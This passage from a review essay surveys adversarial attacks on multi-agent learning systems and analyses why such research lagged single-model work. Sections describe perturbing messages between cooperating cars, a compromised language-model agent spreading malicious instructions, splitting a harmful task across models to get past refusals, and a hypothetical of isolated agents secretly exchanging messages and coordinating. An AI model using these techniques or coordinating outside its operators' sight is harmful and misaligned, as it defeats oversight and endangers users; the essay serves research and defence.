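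Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, count the work by Gleave's group among studies that give the attacker unrealistic control over an agent's actions. That objection makes sense for a cooperative team, where the attacker would have to hijack a member, but not for a rival in a game or a market, which already controls its own program. A trading firm attacking a rival might find it harder to meet the other assumption, that the victim stays the same through a very large number of practice games.

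### Messages between cooperating vehicles

Self-driving cars could see around obstacles by sharing what their sensors detect. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied a system in which each car processes its laser scans with a neural network and sends the resulting lists of numbers to the others. A receiving car combines these lists with its own to locate other vehicles. The researchers used simulated scans based on recordings from real cars.

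A malicious car could send anything, but extreme values would be easy to spot, so Tu and colleagues allowed it to change each number by at most 0.1. They computed the changes with the gradient methods used on images, aiming to hide real vehicles and create imaginary ones. Random noise of the same size had no effect. The table gives detection scores out of 100, where a detection counts only if its position closely matches a real object's.

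| How the receiver combines messages | 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, no attack | 82.1 | 89.3 | 92.4 |
| Simple average, one attacker | 0.9 | 12.9 | 41.8 |
| Network that uses averages, no attack | 82.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Network that uses averages, one attacker | 7.6 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| Network that uses medians, no attack | 82.1 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| Network that uses medians, one attacker | 12.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 |

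Adding honest cars made this system safer because each one reduced the attacker's influence. The proof that one Byzantine participant can control any average does not apply here, because it assumes that the participant can send numbers of any size, whereas the limit of 0.1 caps this attacker's influence. Medians help for the same reason as in the hospital example, though they slightly reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking.

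More attackers did more damage, especially when they planned together. With three attackers among four cars, the score fell to 24.3 if each computed its changes alone and to 12.1 if they coordinated.

Adversarial training worked well. A network trained against three coordinated attackers scored 88.5 under that attack and 89.6 without one. A network trained against only one attacker scored 75.3 when it faced three, so the defender has to guess the number of attackers correctly or overestimate it. These figures may be optimistic, because the attackers took only one gradient step per frame, starting from the previous frame's changes, to keep up with moving traffic. The re-tests of image defences suggest that an attack with more steps would do better.

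An attacker without the receiving network's parameters did much worse. Changes computed on a substitute network lowered the two-car score only from 82.2 to 81.3, because two networks trained for the same task can represent the same scene with different numbers. When the attacker eavesdropped on real messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones, the score fell to about 72. Tu and colleagues regard this as the more practical attack. That is probably true for an outsider, but they also assume that every car runs the same network, so anyone who hijacks one car might already have the parameters of all of them.

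### Choosing which member to attack

In other experiments, an outsider alters what members of a cooperative team observe. The attacker first has to choose which members to mislead, because a team can often make up for one member's mistake. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) describes a program that looks, at every moment, for the few agents and the actions by those agents that would hurt the team most. The program then computes a small change to each chosen agent's observations that leads the agent to take the harmful action.

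The first step requires an estimate of how well the team will do after any combination of actions. The attacker may not have the estimate that the developers used in training, and that estimate assumes that every agent acts sensibly, which the attacker wants to prevent. Zhou and Liu therefore trained a new one by watching the team while it sometimes acted at random. They report that their method does particularly well when the attacker can mislead only a few agents.

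Chen and colleagues' 2025 attack on cooperating agents follows a similar plan, but misleads only one agent at a time and doesn't use the victims' parameters. The attacker trains imitations of the agents from their observed behaviour and computes the changes on those. In eight simulated environments, the attack did more damage than four earlier ones in nearly every test, and it was harder for existing detectors to notice. Chen and colleagues call the setting "strict black-box", which is a little misleading because the attacker may take full control of an agent's actions while preparing the attack, and chooses its victims using the state of the whole environment.

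A dishonest member can do harm without altering anyone's observations if the others trust what it reports. Some teams learn by consensus, with members repeatedly averaging their estimates. Suppose two honest agents both start with an estimate of 4, and a third always reports 10. After one round of averaging, the honest agents' estimate is 6, then about 7.3, then 8.2, and it keeps approaching 10. Figura and colleagues (2021) studied such attacks on consensus learning and found that a single adversary could make all the other agents pursue a goal of its choosing.

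In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Standen and colleagues (2023) reviewed attacks on teams of learning agents, concentrating on agents that had finished training. Existing ways of describing attacks did not fit these systems well, so they proposed new ones that cover how the attacker reaches the agents and when it acts. They concluded that multi-agent reinforcement learning needs better defences before anyone uses it in real applications.

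### Disturbing what agents believe

Agents that cooperate often have to guess what their partners know. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, asked whether an attacker could target those guesses. Their paper is a preliminary draft, revised in 2022, so its results may change.

The experiments used a trading game for two players. Each player privately receives one of 12 items. The first player sends one of 12 possible utterances to the second, who then sends one back. Each player then privately requests one of 144 possible trades. Both earn a reward of 1 if their requests match the items they hold, and nothing otherwise. Players who requested trades at random would succeed about once in 20,700 games. The utterances have no fixed meaning, but 12 are enough to name every item, so players who develop a shared code can always succeed.

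The learning method tracks public beliefs, the probabilities that an observer who has heard everything would give to each player's possible items. The attacker, who knew all the agents' parameters, altered these beliefs during training with the fast gradient sign method. Fujimoto and Pedersen tried budgets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and trained each group five times, with a different random seed each time.

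In nearly every run without an attack, the agents reached the best possible result after about 1,000 rounds of training, but they did not settle on it when attacked. Larger attack budgets did more damage on average, and even the smallest had a statistically significant effect.

The budgets are very large for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. If the players' code is working, an utterance makes the belief in one item 1 and in all the others 0. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could move all these values to 0.5, which would erase what the player had said. Failure with budgets of 0.5 and 0.7 is hardly surprising, so the result for 0.3 is the most informative. But without a comparison group trained on random noise of the same size, like the one Tu and colleagues had, we can't tell how much of the damage required an adversary.

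Fujimoto and Pedersen also describe two attacks that they did not test. One applies to large populations whose members learn from the average of everybody's observations. Small changes to many observations can add up in that average, much as in the 1,000-input example. In the other, an attacker learns to disturb agents until they stop cooperating and start exploiting one another. Fujimoto and Pedersen conclude that they have shown all three learning methods to be vulnerable, but their experiment covers only the one based on beliefs.

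Both players in the experiment are trying to complete the trade, and neither is hostile. The attacker is outside the system and can change their beliefs directly while they learn. The attack is closer to poisoning two models than to one market participant deceiving another.

### Can safe agents form an unsafe system?

Researchers now build systems of language-model agents, which exchange ordinary text and can use tools such as email. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues claim that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, which they call "non-compositionality". For example, one agent may be able to read confidential files but not send email, while another can send email but not open the files. Each passes its own safety test, but confidential information leaves the company if the second agent emails out a summary written by the first.

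An example like this shows that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. It is much harder to establish how often this happens in practice. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that even reading every message might not reveal the problem. Interaction can also make a system safer, as it did when Tu and colleagues added honest cars.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of cooperating language-model agents in which an attacker had taken over one agent. Malicious instructions spread from that agent to others, including some it had not contacted directly. Warning the agents, or giving them false memories of having handled such instructions safely, reduced the spread but tended to make them worse at working together. These results support Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' concern about spreading faults, but they don't show whether agents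 that are all safe can form an unsafe system, because one agent was already compromised.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, comes closer. A person divided a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't, giving each the parts it could complete and would not refuse. The combination produced harmful results, such as insecure code, much more often than either model alone. But a human attacker combined the models, which did not interact on their own. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hagag and colleagues as showing that a system's design, such as which agents can communicate and which share memory, affects which threats appear. If so, a result from one design may not hold for another.

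It is also debatable whether agents all owned by one company count as a decentralised AI system. Suppose a company tests a thousand agents meant to be isolated from one another, but they find a way to exchange messages and start working together. A safety assessment that assumed separate agents would then not describe the system they had formed.

The company in this example owns all the agents and set their task, which suggests that they aren't decentralised. They also have no evident conflict of interest, so in Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' terms they would be a cooperative, distributed system. But if the agents can organise something the company never asked for, it doesn't control all their decisions. Whether they count as decentralised therefore depends on whether "control" in the definition means authority or what happens in practice. Either way, such a case would provide little evidence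 about how agents belonging to rival firms would treat each other.

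## How much faster the study of single models grew, and why

It is unclear what counts as a decentralised AI system, so any count of the research on such systems is also uncertain. Fujimoto and Pedersen cite more than 6,000 papers on attacks against single learners, and estimate that there are "fewer than one half dozen" on attacks in cooperative AI, the study of how learning agents can work together. Taken literally, these figures give a ratio of at least 1,200 to 1.

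### Carlini's list

The figure of 6,000 comes from a list kept by Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the re-tests of defences described earlier. He tried to include every paper about adversarial examples on the preprint site arXiv. Carlini's (2018) reading guide for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, puts the list at "1000+" papers. Fujimoto and Pedersen give over 6,000 as of March 2022. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025.

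These are running totals, so they rise even when the number of papers written each year does not. The list gained roughly 5,000 papers in the 28 months from November 2019 to March 2022, and about 7,700 in the next 42 months. Both rates are about 180 a month, though the first is rough because "1000+" and "over 6,000" are not exact counts. Output therefore seems to have been high and fairly steady after 2019, with most of the acceleration coming earlier.

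A research group at Waseda University has continued the list with a classifier, trained on Carlini's entries, that scores new papers by the words they use. The group includes every paper that scores at least 40%. This added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 244 a month.

The apparent increase of a third comes from two methods that aren't strictly comparable. In testing, the classifier ranked a random paper from Carlini's list above a random paper not on it 99.8% of the time. But far more papers don't belong on the list than do, so even a low error rate can add many. If 20,000 unrelated papers appeared in a month and the classifier wrongly accepted 0.3% of them, that would add 60 papers, enough to explain the whole increase. The August 2026 entries include one on detecting attacks on web databases and one on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu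 and Tamil, neither of which appears from its title to be about adversarial examples.

### Six thousand against half a dozen

Fujimoto and Pedersen describe the 6,000 papers as research on supervised learning and single-agent reinforcement learning. But Carlini calls his list unfiltered, and its subject does not exclude adversarial examples made for groups of learners. The Waseda continuation includes such work. Of its 226 entries for August 2026, at least six have federated learning in the title and three more concern attacks on multi-agent systems, which together make up about 4%.

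The smaller number is harder to check, because Fujimoto and Pedersen don't say how they searched. They name only two earlier studies of attacks on cooperating agents, by Tu and colleagues and by Figura and colleagues. Their category also leaves out much of the work described earlier. Krum, the backdoors in federated learning and the robot that won by collapsing on the ground all date from before 2022, but none is about cooperative AI in their sense.

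*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) gives a partial count of the missing work by counting the attack and defence papers that reviews of AI security cite. One of those reviews covers gradient inversion in federated learning, where an attacker reconstructs a participant's private data from its updates, and cites 50 attack papers. The table shows how the ratio of attack to defence papers changes as the category widens.

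| What counts as research on several learners | Papers | Single-learner papers for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in cooperative AI, at most | 5 | 1,200 |
| Those, plus the attacks in the review of gradient inversion | 55 | 109 |
| The first five, plus 4% of the 6,000 moved across | 245 | 24 |
| An invented total of 1,000 for federated learning, Byzantine robustness and multi-agent reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 6 |

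Only the first row uses a published estimate of the whole category. The review in the second row appeared in 2025, so some of its 50 papers may have been published after March 2022. The third row is based on the assumption that the list had the same mix of subjects in 2022 as in August 2026, which is doubtful.

The wider categories also make the comparison less even, because they include gradient inversion and Byzantine updates, which aren't adversarial examples. If the decentralised count includes these, the single-model count should include poisoning, model extraction and membership inference, which would raise the ratio again.

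Still, the gap is probably real. Even if three times as many of the August 2026 papers dealt with several learners, nearly nine in ten would not. But the figure of 1,200 to 1 compares a whole field with one narrow topic, so it is weak evidence of how much researchers neglected hostile participants in general.

### Growth compared with the rest of AI

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts English-language research articles by topic in its Research Almanac. For 2019 to 2024, it found 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning with at least one author at an organisation in China. ETO reports that this is 27% of the world total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. That is more than twice as many as Carlini lists, probably because ETO covers a broader subject and more than one website.

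The Almanac has similar pages for AI as a whole and for autonomy. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, autonomy includes self-driving technology and collaborative and multi-agent systems. The table shows how much the number of articles grew between 2019 and 2024 for the eight countries that appear on all three pages.

| Country | Adversarial machine learning | All AI | Autonomy |
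|---|---|---|---|
| China | 105% | 119% | 268% |
| United States | −9% | 35% | 28% |
| India | 395% | 212% | 444% |
| United Kingdom | 23% | 48% | 36% |
| Germany | −13% | 43% | 28% |
| Japan | 12% | 14% | 44% |
| South Korea | 64% | 87% | 156% |
| Canada | 42% | 43% | 89% |

Research on adversarial machine learning grew more slowly than AI research as a whole everywhere except India. In the United States, the number of articles on adversarial machine learning fell by 9% while AI research grew by 35%, so its share of American AI research fell by about a third.

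Research on autonomy grew faster than research on adversarial machine learning in all eight countries. The autonomy topic covers everything about self-driving cars and cooperating machines, and carmakers such as BMW and Honda are among the companies that publish the most on it. Its growth shows more interest in machines that interact, but not necessarily more research on how to attack them.

Research on adversarial machine learning grew faster than cybersecurity research in China and India, where cybersecurity research grew by 40% and 87%, but not in the United States, where it grew by 1%. Research on large language models grew by 886% worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that AI safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but warns that the figures are estimates because the model that sorts the articles makes some mistakes. The counts also leave out articles published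 only in Chinese.

The study of single models grew fastest before 2019, and between 2019 and 2024 it grew no faster than the rest of AI. Yuan and colleagues tabulated 18 studies of attack methods from before November 2017, and two years later Carlini's list had passed 1,000 papers. This comparison exaggerates the jump because only Yuan and colleagues were selective. Still, AI research as a whole only slightly more than doubled from 2017 to 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*.

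Any explanation of the gap therefore has to account mainly for the early lead of research on single models. Fujimoto and Pedersen don't offer an explanation. Other authors have suggested reasons for related patterns, such as attacks outnumbering defences, but every explanation below infers that those reasons also apply to the difference between single models and groups of learners.

### A precise problem with cheap tests

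An adversarial example is easy to define and test because researchers only need to check whether altering the input within a set limit changes the model's label. *Position* (2025) asserts that the early field worked on simple models with well-defined objectives, but doesn't claim that this is why the field grew.

The organisers of the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) hoped that a shared test would speed up research. They noticed that someone who proposed a new attack couldn't easily tell whether the attack was strong or the defence used to test it was badly built. So they ran every submitted attack on the same set of pictures, then gave all the altered pictures to every submitted defence. An attack scored a point each time it fooled a defence, and a defence scored a point for each picture it classified correctly.

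Testing every attack against every defence takes little computation because the altered pictures can be reused. With ten attacks, ten defences and 1,000 pictures, the organisers would compute 10,000 altered pictures and classify each of them ten times. In a game between several learners, an attacker's move changes what the others do next, so researchers have to run every pairing from the beginning. RobustBench later provided a similarly convenient, permanent test for image defences.

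Federated learning fits this explanation rather well. Its problem is also precise, since a researcher can state how many of the $n$ participants are dishonest and measure the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reviews of single attacks on federated learning cite dozens of papers. Even success is harder to define in cooperative AI, which had fewer than six papers by Fujimoto and Pedersen's estimate.

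But a precise problem is neither sufficient nor necessary for rapid growth. Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a well-defined game in 2004, yet the subject stayed small for a decade. Jailbreaks are poorly defined and hard to evaluate, if *Position* is right, but one 2024 survey of them in Zhang's sample already cites 53 attack papers.

### Models and code that anyone can use

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, say that the information needed for an attack is fairly easy to get. The best classifiers mostly use well-known architectures and the same standard loss function, and an attacker who lacks the parameters can use a substitute. Their point is about attackers, but the same advantages apply to a doctoral student looking for a first project.

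Existing attacks also work on new targets with little change. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Nowroozi and colleagues that took attacks developed for image classifiers, including PGD, DeepFool and the saliency-map attack, and used them on classifiers of computer network data. The success rates ranged from 63% to 100%. Other researchers adapted the fast gradient sign method and PGD to systems that recognise people's gestures from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. Each new kind of classifier could be the subject of another paper, and by 2023 there were classifiers for radio signals, credit scores and medical scans.

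Ready-made attack programs presumably helped too. AutoAttack, the best-known standard test, can't have caused the early growth, because it appeared only in 2020, when Carlini's list already had more than 1,000 entries.

Researchers who wanted to attack several learners sometimes had the tools they needed. Fujimoto and Pedersen used another group's published code for their trading game, and their experiment took only 20 training runs on rented graphics processors, which is within reach of most university laboratories. KataGo, the Go program that later lost to unusual play, was also publicly available. Public tools can explain why attacks on image classifiers were easy to repeat, but lack of access doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle elsewhere by 2021.

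### Attacks, defences and more attacks

Publishing a defence encourages others to break it, which leads to work on a better defence. Zhang comes closest to saying that this cycle affects how many papers researchers write, though Zhang's aim is to explain why attack papers outnumber defence papers.

Zhang collected the references of 16 systematisation-of-knowledge papers on AI security and labelled each cited work as an attack, a defence or something else, according to its main contribution. Without duplicates, the sample contained 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The numbers of attack and defence papers were close until about 2015. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers from 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang warns that recent work takes years to appear in reviews.

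The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on provable robustness cites 19 and 162. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews together cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. Leaving out only the black-box review lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out only the provable robustness review raises it to 1.92. Zhang is still right that reviews commonly cite more attacks than defences, since 12 of the 16 do so according to the paper's list, although the number given in its text is 11.

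For a further group of surveys, Zhang reports an average of 2.15 attacks for every defence. This is the average of 15 ratios, and it leaves out a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it lowers the average to about 2.03. Averaging ratios also gives heavy weight to a few lopsided surveys. The 16 surveys with both counts cite 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers in all, a ratio of only 1.45 to 1.

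The differences between conferences are larger. The ratio of attack papers to defence papers is 2.10 in security venues and 1.12 in AI venues. At some general AI conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counted the papers on evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023 and found 21 on attacks and 4 on defences.

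Zhang gives several reasons for the surplus:

- An attack has to succeed only once, perhaps on one version of one model, while readers expect a defence to hold against attacks nobody has tried yet. Gradient inversion, for example, often works best when a participant computes its update from a single training example, but a defence has to cope with ordinary conditions as well.
- Each new model gives attackers a new target, so an old technique can produce a new result.
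- A laboratory can copy a neural network by measuring the physical signals from the chip that runs it, using ordinary equipment. Preventing this may require a redesigned chip, which few academics can build.
- Companies may keep their defences secret, so the published record can contain few defences even where many are in use.

The re-tests described earlier suggest that breaking defences explains less of this than the idea of a cycle implies. Three papers examined 32 defences between them. If most breaks came in batches like that, the cycle would produce more defence papers than attack papers. The surplus of attack papers must come largely from elsewhere, most likely from new targets. Carlini and colleagues had already observed in 2019 that research on attacks in new domains and under new threat models was flourishing while defences made slow progress.

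Too many broken defences may even slow the cycle. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* raises the concern that early failures have made reviewers distrust any new defence. It describes a defence that reviewers rejected for a conference in 2020 because they thought it only hid the gradient, although they had no attack that defeated it. Their suspicion was understandable because many defences had failed for that reason, but it would discourage people from working on defences.

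Zhang considers the objection that a young field should study attacks first, because nobody can defend against threats they don't understand. Zhang replies that the gap between attacks and defences should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened. This reply isn't decisive because, as Zhang points out elsewhere, new kinds of model kept appearing, and researchers had to start again on finding out how each one fails.

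Attacks outnumber defences in federated learning too, so this pattern isn't specific to single models. In Zhang's sample, the two systematisation papers on federated learning have ratios of 1.8 and 2.9, and the one survey of it with both counts has a ratio of 1.8. The exchange of attacks and defences can explain why a subject keeps producing papers once it has started, and so why an early lead lasts, but not why single models got that lead.

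### The puzzle itself

Scientific curiosity may have contributed more to the early growth. Nobody could explain the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues had found, so even researchers with no interest in security had a reason to study them. The long dispute over whether linearity, geometry or non-robust features explained the examples shows that many such researchers took part.

The idea that this curiosity made the subject grow is an inference, but Zhang claims something similar. Zhang argues that attack papers keep their prestige even after the attack is out of date, because readers treat a new vulnerability as an insight into how a system behaves, while defences look like temporary repairs. The figures for computer vision, where the puzzle arose, are consistent with this. In Zhang's sample, attacks outnumber defences by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR and 17 to 1 at ECCV, two leading vision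 conferences.

Curiosity can't account for most of the later papers, however. Judging by their titles, few of the August 2026 papers on the Waseda list try to explain anything. Most of the titles name a particular target, such as malware detectors, chest X-rays, traffic signs or thermal cameras. Groups of learners have also produced surprises, including the defeat of a superhuman Go program, but these didn't lead to a comparable increase in papers.

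### Other names for the same work

Some of the gap may exist only because research on systems with several learners goes by other names. Distributed computing researchers write about Byzantine participants, and reinforcement learning researchers write about adversarial policies or attacks on consensus. Others use "cooperative AI" or "multi-agent security". ETO files multi-agent systems under autonomy, together with self-driving cars. A search for "adversarial attack" will miss part of this work, as the search by Tekeste and colleagues probably did.

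This is an inference from the vocabulary, since no count using all these terms is available to confirm it. If it is right, a wider search should find many papers that Fujimoto and Pedersen missed. Their omission would make the gap look larger than it is, but would not explain the gap that remains.

Research on single models can also be scattered across many venues. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that learn from tables of data, such as loan applications or records of network traffic. It found 53 publications in 46 venues. Nearly all of these attacks are on single models, and the publications are as scattered as any on multi-agent systems, but a careful search could still find them.

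The review also found that the number of such papers levelled off after 2021, and suggests that interest moved to large pre-trained models and generative AI. Tables are among the most common kinds of data in business, so 53 publications is very few. Research on single models grew unevenly. Much of the early growth was in attacks on images, while some other single-model topics stayed small for years, as did the work on cooperating agents.

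### Classifiers came first

A simpler explanation is that companies used spam filters and malware detectors long before they used groups of learning agents. The early attacks in Biggio and Roli's history were on this kind of classifier, but Biggio and Roli don't use that to explain why other systems were neglected. Fujimoto and Pedersen, writing in the early 2020s, still treat widespread interaction between intelligent systems as about to happen, and give automated cars and planes as examples.

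Some learning programs were already interacting, so a lack of decentralised systems to study evidently does not fully explain why researchers studied them less. Trading programs compete with one another and would have been a natural place to study hostile participants. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which small changes to market data mislead a trading program, but as they describe it, this research concerned a single program that someone feeds altered inputs. The habits and methods researchers had learned on images probably mattered as well.

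Federated learning supports the timing explanation better. Google's phone keyboard gave researchers a system with an enormous number of participants, and many papers on dishonest participants appeared while such systems were coming into use. But this also fits the idea that researchers prefer precisely defined problems, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What happened after 2023

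Agents built on large language models began to spread in 2023. If timing matters, the number of papers on attacks among several agents should have grown faster from about then than the number on adversarial attacks in general. The ideal test would count both kinds of paper for each year with the same search terms. ETO's figure of 165% worldwide growth in autonomy research can't replace that test, because it covers 2019 to 2024 as a single period and includes all research on the topic.

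As a rougher check, the Waseda list has three August 2026 titles about attacks on multi-agent systems. They concern a chain of language-model agents, a group of trading agents and a team of robots that follow written prompts. Such systems seem to have hardly existed before 2023. Three papers a month would make 36 a year, whereas Fujimoto and Pedersen estimated that fewer than six had ever been written by 2022. Over the same period, the monthly total for the whole field rose by a third at most.

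The timing explanation predicts this, but a single month is a small sample, and Fujimoto and Pedersen may have missed earlier work. They also counted only attacks in cooperative AI, so they might not have counted all three of these papers. Research on every aspect of language models also grew enormously in these years, so studies of attacks on groups of them might have increased even if nobody had used such groups outside a laboratory. The August list contains many more papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection against single models than on attacks among agents.

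The list may also undercount the newer work. Its classifier was trained on papers collected up to September 2025, and it scores many papers on image attacks above 90%. The three multi-agent papers scored 71%, 62% and 59%. Others that use less familiar terms could easily score below the 40% needed for inclusion.
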